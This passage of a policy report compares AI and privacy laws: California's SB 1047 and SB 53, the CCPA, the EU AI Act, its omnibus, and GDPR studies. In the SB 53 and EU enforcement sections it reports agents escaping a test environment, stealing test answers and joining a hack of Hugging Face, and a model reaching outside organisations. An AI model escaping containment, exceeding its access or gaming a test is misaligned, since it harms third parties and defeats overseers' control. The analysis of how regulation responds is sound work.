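Wiener put many of the group's recommendations into SB 53. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended the bill to require developers to disclose whether they could shut down their models. This was much weaker than the requirement in SB 1047, under which developers would have had to be able to shut them down.

Legislators cut the bill further in early September, shortly before the final votes, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use only internally. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm".

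According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by rule. The final version instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend updates to the legislature. One of the bill's sponsors told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). That is to be expected when one person can veto a bill and has just shown he is willing to do so.

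Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers covered | All developers of such models | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
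| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
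| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Insurance | None | None |

SB 1047's first penalty could have reached $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The $50 million precaution in the earlier worked example would not be worth taking just to avoid a $1 million penalty, even if the penalty were certain. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough" (quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025).

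### What SB 53 has produced

The law's most visible effect is that large developers now publish safety frameworks. Several had already published similar documents voluntarily, so the main change is that a company can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing this when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied it, arguing that its framework did not require the safeguards in question. A developer that wants to avoid such disputes can write a vaguer framework. ARI points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists and whistleblowers, and on the attorney general suspecting a violation.

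Incident reporting failed in its first major case, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

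The September 2025 amendment is a likely reason. Under the final text, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the hack caused neither. This change of a few words excluded losses of control that could give warning before anyone is hurt. Another category covers models that deceive their developers, but it exempts some evaluations.

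Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own, or a failure of its controls, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the hack, since an auditor might or might not have noticed the flawed test environment in early 2026.

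SB 1047, which was vetoed, would at least have given the state more information afterwards, because the attorney general could have asked for an unredacted audit. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and the groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a lawsuit on November 16 accusing OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

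Bonta's case relies on legal ideas much older than frontier AI. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety and argues that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order new practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, general law will give California some of the control that its frontier AI law does not provide.

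There is little evidence on how well companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't check incident reports or assessments of internal models, because the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest. The state's first summary of incidents is due in 2027.

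In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) study how California should carry out the law rather than whether companies obey it. They defend the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies while lawmakers are still uncertain. That purpose is reasonable, but the law did badly by this standard too in the summer, because the evidence about the hack came from OpenAI's own announcement and the investigators it let in.

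### First step or substitute

For most of its first year, SB 53 was cited in response to people who wanted more regulation. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the veto after the hack, a spokesperson said the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated".

Newsom began to update it that September. He signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent verification organisations. An earlier version of SB 813, which included a shield against tort suits, had failed. He then issued an executive order seeking advice on placing verifiers inside laboratories, widening the definition of an incident and requiring a "kill switch". Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

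The recommendations came out in November. Newsom's office announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that they include mandatory state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further changes that would reverse some of the cuts made in September 2025. For example, whistleblower protection would again cover contractors, and developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

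The panel also recommended that California consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. A METR employee had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assigning auditors would address much of Weil's objection to verifiers who depend on their clients' goodwill. But Lost Coast Outpost's list of the recommendations includes neither liability to victims nor mandatory insurance.

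These plans are evidence that a weak law need not prevent a stronger one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the *ASSURE Act* (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Its sponsors, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, had also sponsored SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for stronger safeguards in August 2026.

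SB 53 may not deserve much of the credit, though, because the hacks would have frightened people without it. A fairer claim is that the law gave legislators definitions and reporting duties to amend, and kept a coalition together until further legislation became politically feasible.

The delay was also harmful if the stronger duties were worth having. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That roughly fits the dates, since the bill's annual audits would have started in January 2026, and the state now has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving verifiers. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had signed the letter against SB 1047, said they did not regret signing. Khanna still thinks the federal government is the better regulator.

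### How the law spread

New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but New York did so by weakening a stronger bill. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version would have forbidden the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it largely along the lines of SB 53, with a maximum penalty of $3 million.

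New York kept some improvements on SB 53, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new oversight office. So SB 53 probably made it easier for other states to pass a law, but harder for them to go much further than California did. Both effects matter when judging whether to pass weak laws as a first step.

### A privacy law written in a week

The California Consumer Privacy Act, by contrast, grew out of a proposed ballot measure. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million collecting signatures for the measure, and more than 600,000 people signed. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by June 28, 2018. Legislators put the deal into an existing bill on June 21, and both houses passed it with no votes against, a few hours before the deadline.

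The companies had good reason to accept the act, because legislators can amend an ordinary statute much more easily than a law passed by voters, and because Mactaggart's measure would have let consumers sue over a wide range of violations. The act let people see and delete their data and stop its sale, but mostly limited their lawsuits to data breaches.

In veto-player terms, the signatures changed what would happen if nobody agreed. On the strictness scale used earlier, a company that prefers a 0 to a 5 will still accept a 5 if the likely alternative is a 7. Supporters of SB 1047 had encouraging polls but no stricter alternative to threaten, so Newsom could veto the bill and keep the existing law.

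The state published its main estimate of the act's cost more than a year after passing it. An assessment for the attorney general in August 2019 put initial compliance costs at up to $55 billion, about 1.8 percent of the state's yearly output. This was a forecast based on assumed costs, from $50,000 for a business with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500.

Studies of the act's effects have had mixed results. In 2020, Consumer Reports had 543 Californians ask 214 data brokers to stop selling their data. On 42.5 percent of the brokers' websites, at least one of three testers could not find the required opt-out link. But Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found in *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* (2023) that Californians became more likely to apply for mortgages from online lenders, which use more personal data than banks do. This may be because people share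 data more readily when they have some control over it.

Legislators corrected the act within three months and amended it several times in 2019. Mactaggart thought companies were trying to weaken it, so he went back to the voters with Proposition 24, which passed in 2020 with 56 percent of the vote. It created a privacy agency and lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority only if the change furthers the purpose of protecting privacy. That makes the law easy to strengthen but hard to weaken, even when a rule turns out to be too strict.

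### Election deepfakes

Newsom signed other AI laws around the time he vetoed SB 1047. IRIS Merlin, a European legal bulletin, reports that by his own count he signed 17 laws on generative AI in 30 days, and that they mainly concerned deepfakes and digital likenesses. On September 17, 2024, he signed two meant to protect elections. AB 2839 banned people from spreading certain deceptive AI-made content about candidates and elections, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it.

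The legislature had spent seven months on AB 2839, but the law took effect at once, seven weeks before a presidential election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued immediately. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law after 15 days, calling it a hammer instead of a scalpel. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2839 for violating the right to free speech and AB 2655 for conflicting with the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

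A third law from the same day, AB 2355, requires political committees to label advertisements that use AI. It imposes a disclosure duty on known advertisers instead of banning speech by anyone, and those rulings did not affect it. This is good evidence for the premise that details decide whether a rule works. Lawyers could have foreseen the problem with the other two laws, because courts have long been hostile to bans on political speech. Their advice would have cost less than a year of litigation over laws that did almost nothing.

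### Rules on automated decisions

Proposition 24 also required the new privacy agency to write rules on automated decisions. The agency's first full proposal, in late 2024, covered software that helps make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, as well as some advertising and AI training. The agency estimated that the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year.

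After business groups, legislators and Newsom objected, the agency removed the parts on advertising and AI training in May 2025 and limited the rules to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. The estimated first-year cost fell to $1.2 billion, and the portion from the rules on automated decisions fell by 83 percent, to $143 million. The agency finished the rules that September, and businesses that use such software have until January 2027 to comply.

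The narrower rules cost less but also protect fewer people, so the lower cost alone does not make them better. A company can now avoid them by having a person make the final decision. But California drafted this exemption more carefully than New York City drafted its hiring law. The person must understand the software's output, consider other information and have authority to overrule the software.

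Proposition 24 had made it hard for legislators to weaken the privacy act, so opponents of strict rules pressured the agency instead. Making a statute hard to amend does little to protect the decisions it leaves to an agency.

### What depends on California

Ballot measures gave privacy advocates leverage that doesn't exist in Congress or in about half the states. AI campaigners have begun to use them as well. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival ballot proposals on chatbots and children. Newsom signed laws restricting chatbots to protect children that September. But companies can also use the threat of a ballot measure, because they can afford the several million dollars it costs to collect enough signatures.

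California's politics also make it unusually easy to fix a law after it passes. Democrats hold the governorship and large majorities in both houses, so the governor is often the only veto player who matters. Newsom is widely expected to run for president and was criticising Trump's record on AI by 2026. Once he wanted stronger rules, few others in Sacramento could stop him from proposing them. In Congress, stronger rules would require several people to change their minds at the same time.

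The AI companies based in California give the state leverage, but they also employ lobbyists, pay taxes and provide jobs. The industry does not have a single political position, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave Wiener hundreds of thousands of dollars when he ran for Congress in 2026. A small state can copy the text of California's law, but a developer could withhold a new model from that state's residents at little cost. Leaving California would mean moving thousands of engineers, and the developer would still have to follow the state's rules on models it offers to Californians.

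## The European Union: the AI Act, the abandoned liability law and measured effects

The closest thing to an official test of mandatory AI insurance took place in the European Union. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member governments vote, must then agree on the text. An idea can therefore fail because the Commission never proposes it, even if Parliament supports it.

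### Compulsory insurance with a €2 million cap

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) asked the Commission to propose a law on harm from AI and included a complete draft. Members approved it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

The draft applied to operators, meaning whoever controls the risk of running an AI system, such as a company that runs driverless buses or one that continuously supplies their data and software support. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, even when the system acted on its own, and would have had to carry liability insurance, as car owners do. For all other AI, courts would have presumed the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

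The limits on compensation were low. An operator would have paid at most €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or other serious economic loss. Everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system would have had to share these amounts. If a driverless bus injured 50 people and did €500,000 of harm to each, the total harm would be €25 million, but each victim would get only €40,000 from the operator.

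With a cap this low, insurance does little to prevent catastrophes. In the earlier worked example, halving the 1 percent chance of an accident saved a fully insured firm $100 million a year in premiums. With liability capped at €2 million, the same reduction in risk would save it €10,000. The draft left victims free to make other claims, including product liability claims against the manufacturer, but it didn't require insurance for amounts above the cap.

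Parliament worried that insurers might not sell even this much cover. It acknowledged that they lacked data on past claims, and did not want uncertainty to make premiums so high that they held back research. It rejected an EU fund to fill the gaps, but encouraged governments to set up temporary funds for disasters whose damage far exceeded the caps. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, argued against compulsory cover for AI because it considered the risks too varied and the data too thin, even though the mandate would have brought insurers more customers.

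### A weaker directive that failed too

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive without strict liability or compulsory insurance. Its impact assessment had considered both for the riskiest uses of AI. The Commission chose to start by making negligence easier to prove, and to review the need for stronger measures five years later.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive* describes the two main changes the directive would have made. Courts could have ordered AI companies to disclose evidence, and under certain conditions they could have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm. For example, if an employer broke a rule requiring a person to check its hiring software's rejections, a rejected applicant who proved this would not also have had to show exactly how the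 missing check led to the rejection. The employer could still have tried to prove that the missing check made no difference.

The directive had few committed supporters. BEUC, the European consumer federation, complained that victims would still have to prove fault. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes governments as indifferent, partly because the EU was already extending its product liability law to software. In Parliament, the internal market committee considered the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked the committee in charge to reject it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

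In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor. Kroet (2025) reports that Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". Some other MEPs and some governments also resisted it, but Euronews (2025) reported in July that the Commission had confirmed its decision. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October.

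This history supports the claim that a design without a constituency fails. The 626 members who voted for insurance in 2020 were voting for a request that imposed no burden on anyone, much like respondents who approve of a rule in a poll. But removing the insurance requirement didn't save the proposal. The weaker version disappointed consumer groups without winning over the people who thought it unnecessary.

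By 2025 the AI Act and the new product liability rules were both law, which also made it easier to call the directive unnecessary. Voss told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that people who thought the AI Act made the directive redundant had missed its purpose. He was right that safety rules don't compensate victims, but the redundancy argument still succeeded. This is some evidence for Dickens's worry that legislators will treat existing rules as a reason not to pass more.

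### What the new product liability law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defective products, meaning products that are less safe than people are entitled to expect. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

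The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It sets no upper limit on damages. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduced in an update after the sale.

But only individuals can claim compensation, not companies. The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. Frontier developers might use this defence often, since nobody fully understands their systems.

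The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face would fall outside this law for at least two reasons, even if it had happened after the start date. The main victim was a company, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. Other national laws might still apply. The directive does not require insurance, so a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe before the directive still could not pay under it.

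### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour. It put uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing in a high-risk tier, with duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. It required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine, and placed no new duties on most other software.

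ChatGPT came out 19 months later and didn't fit this design. The same model can write a poem, screen job applicants or help somebody plan a cyberattack, so its developer cannot assign it to a tier by its intended use. In June 2023 Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of such models.

France, Germany and Italy resisted that November, proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, start-ups they hoped could compete with American companies. Negotiators settled the matter in three days of talks in December 2023, where they also argued about police use of facial recognition.

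Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them against theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold, and can also classify a model below it as having systemic risk if the model is dangerous enough.

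EU legislators left a great deal to others, as delegation theory predicts for such a technical subject. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical standards for high-risk systems, and authorities presume that a company that follows them complies with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. The committee needs engineers who understand the products, but this arrangement gives the industry a large say in what the law requires.

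For general-purpose models, independent experts drafted a code of practice after consulting about a thousand participants. They finished it in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it complies in some other way.

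### The digital omnibus

The Act became law in August 2024, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply two years later. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline for the standards, and many governments were slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the rules. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

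The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Supporters also argued that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. Opponents thought the EU was weakening protections in the name of simplification. In a joint letter, 127 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

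| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |
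| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission had first suggested starting the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. Parliament replaced this with fixed dates to give companies certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fixed dates also remove any incentive for engineers employed by the companies to postpone the rules by writing the standards slowly. But the rules may again start before the standards are finished.

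Delaying a rule can be sensible if it is costly to follow without standards. Suppose the high-risk rules would prevent €300 million of harm a year, and following them costs €200 million a year with standards but €400 million without. Starting before the standards are ready would then lose €100 million a year. But if the rules prevented €500 million of harm a year, starting early would gain €100 million a year, and the 16-month delay would cost society about €133 million. The reasons given in the omnibus concern the cost of complying, but judging the delay also requires an estimate of the harm the rules would prevent.

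Besides changing dates, the omnibus loosens the Act's requirements. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), it exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements, though the Commission can add AI safety requirements through the separate machinery law. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so fewer systems count as high-risk.

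Parliament approved its own version in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators failed to agree in April and had little time left. In June, Parliament approved the final deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments came into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

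### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2 the AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the developers. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright.

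Those powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, both during testing. The two companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

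On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By early December, four months into enforcement, the Commission had made no finding against either company and imposed no fine for the hacks.

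The possible penalties are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that is up to $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web.

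Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can remove a dangerous model from the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that it cannot. Under the Act, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It therefore has to rely on fines to make developers comply. Scannell added that a restriction might not matter if people could still reach the model over the internet.

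The AI Office is also small for its task. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began. The EU also has to consider American retaliation. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Parliament, warned in Euronews (2026) that the administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business.

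### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a closed test counts as testing in real-world conditions if the model escapes and attacks somebody else's computers.

Scannell argues that both summer hacks fall under the exemption because the models were in testing. He told Euronews that it would be a stretch to call an escaped agent a product that the company "put into service". The exception for real-world testing doesn't fit well either, because its definition describes planned, temporary trials of a system's intended use, and nobody planned the escapes.

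The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's reporting, quotes an unnamed official who said the Commission would not police the testing phase itself. But the official said that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally might count as putting it on the market.

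The Act's preamble partly supports the Commission. It excuses a developer that uses its own model only internally, unless this affects people's rights, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Preambles help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent enters the real world.

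Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case doesn't give companies enough certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Updating it would require a new Commission proposal and agreement between Parliament and the Council.

The official's interpretation would make the Act work somewhat like liability. A developer could run a badly contained test without breaking the Act, and would have to answer for it only if the model escaped. If two developers used the same flimsy test environment, each with a 5 percent chance of an escape, the one whose model escaped could face a huge fine, while the other would face no penalty and might learn nothing. To prevent a catastrophe that no company could pay for, regulators would need to inspect the test environment beforehand, but the exemption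 seems to cover that stage.

### What the GDPR cost

The EU's AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in detail. Under this privacy law, companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and people can see and delete what companies hold about them. The Commission proposed the law in January 2012 with a long impact assessment, and Members of Parliament submitted almost 4,000 amendments. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and gave companies until May 25, 2018 to prepare.

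*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that left had hardly any users, so their loss did not matter much in itself.

The fall in new apps is more serious, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit and launches fall from 100,000 to 50,000, users lose 50 hits without knowing it. Using a model of the market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that users' long-run benefit from apps would be about a third lower. This figure is less certain than the count of apps because it depends on the model's assumptions and leaves out any gains from better privacy. Google's store is also global, so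 there was no comparison group of apps that the law clearly did not affect.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used, for example to place advertisements or count visitors. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so vendor concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to the others.

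Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. A market of four vendors with 25 percent each scores 2,500, and if one leaves and the others share its business equally, the score rises to about 3,333. The overall increase in concentration after the GDPR had disappeared by the end of 2018, so a study that stopped that summer would have missed the reversal. The increase did last in advertising, where regulators had looked most closely.

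Companies also used less data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Mert Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Relative to the American companies, the European ones reduced their data storage by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. This is a cost to the companies, but one of the law's aims was for them to hold less personal data, so not all of the reduction was unintended.

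### What it did for privacy

People used the new choices when they had them. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied visits to travel websites in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023). After the GDPR, the company that supplied their data could observe about 12.5 percent fewer consumers, but it could track the remaining consumers for longer.

A likely reason is that some people had previously deleted their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so one person could look like several new visitors. Once these people could refuse tracking altogether, they disappeared from the data, and the remaining records became more accurate. Opting out gave them privacy but made everyone else easier to track and more valuable to advertisers.

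Tracking also declined more generally. Klaus Miller, Karlo Lukic and Bernd Skiera followed 294 websites until the end of 2019 and estimated that the GDPR reduced trackers by about four per affected site, or 15 percent. This is a moderate improvement for a law that allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide sales.

Many websites also asked for consent in ways that discouraged people from refusing. Midas Nouwens and colleagues checked consent pop-ups on 680 popular British sites for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) and found that only 11.8 percent met minimal legal requirements. In an accompanying experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Much of the practical effect of the EU's consent rules therefore depended on how websites designed their pop-ups.

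Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of the GDPR's total privacy gains to compare with the loss of apps. The studies measure trackers and opt-outs but don't put a value on them, so we can't tell from these studies whether the GDPR lowered social cost.

### Did preparation time prevent the problems?

The GDPR drove out small apps and, for a while, strengthened Google and Facebook. People often blame side effects like these on haste, but the GDPR was not hasty by any of the tests used for the five laws discussed earlier.

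Official estimates of the GDPR's effects weren't much help. The European Commission and Britain's Ministry of Justice both had plenty of time and experts, but they disagreed on whether the savings would exceed the costs. In 2012 the Commission expected the law to save businesses about €2.3 billion a year, mainly by replacing different national rules with a single set. Later that year the ministry expected it to cost the British economy £100 million to £360 million a year overall.

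The main burden on small companies is that some compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. If complying costs €5,000, an app that earns €3,000 will close, while an app that earns €5 million will lose only 0.1% of its earnings. More time to prepare would only have let the small app close later. Legislators could have exempted more small businesses instead, though some very small apps handle very sensitive data. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk are less likely to force small companies to close, because only a few rich companies train the models those rules cover.

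The AI Act benefited from its slow passage, because if the EU had passed the 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had no rules for models such as ChatGPT. But legislators had not waited for that reason, and the extra time did not help them foresee an agent breaking out of its test environment. The rules on general-purpose models, which they added late and settled in three days of talks, started on schedule, while the EU had to postpone the high-risk rules they had worked on since 2021. This is partly because a handful of large developers can adapt to new rules more easily than thousands of companies waiting for standards.

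The EU has repaired the GDPR and the AI Act at very different speeds. The Commission did not propose a broad fix for cookie pop-ups, which come partly from an older privacy law, until November 2025, seven and a half years after the GDPR took effect. By contrast, the ban on AI that undresses people in photographs was law by July 2026, after a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok early that year. The omnibus was already on its way through Parliament and the Council, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice.
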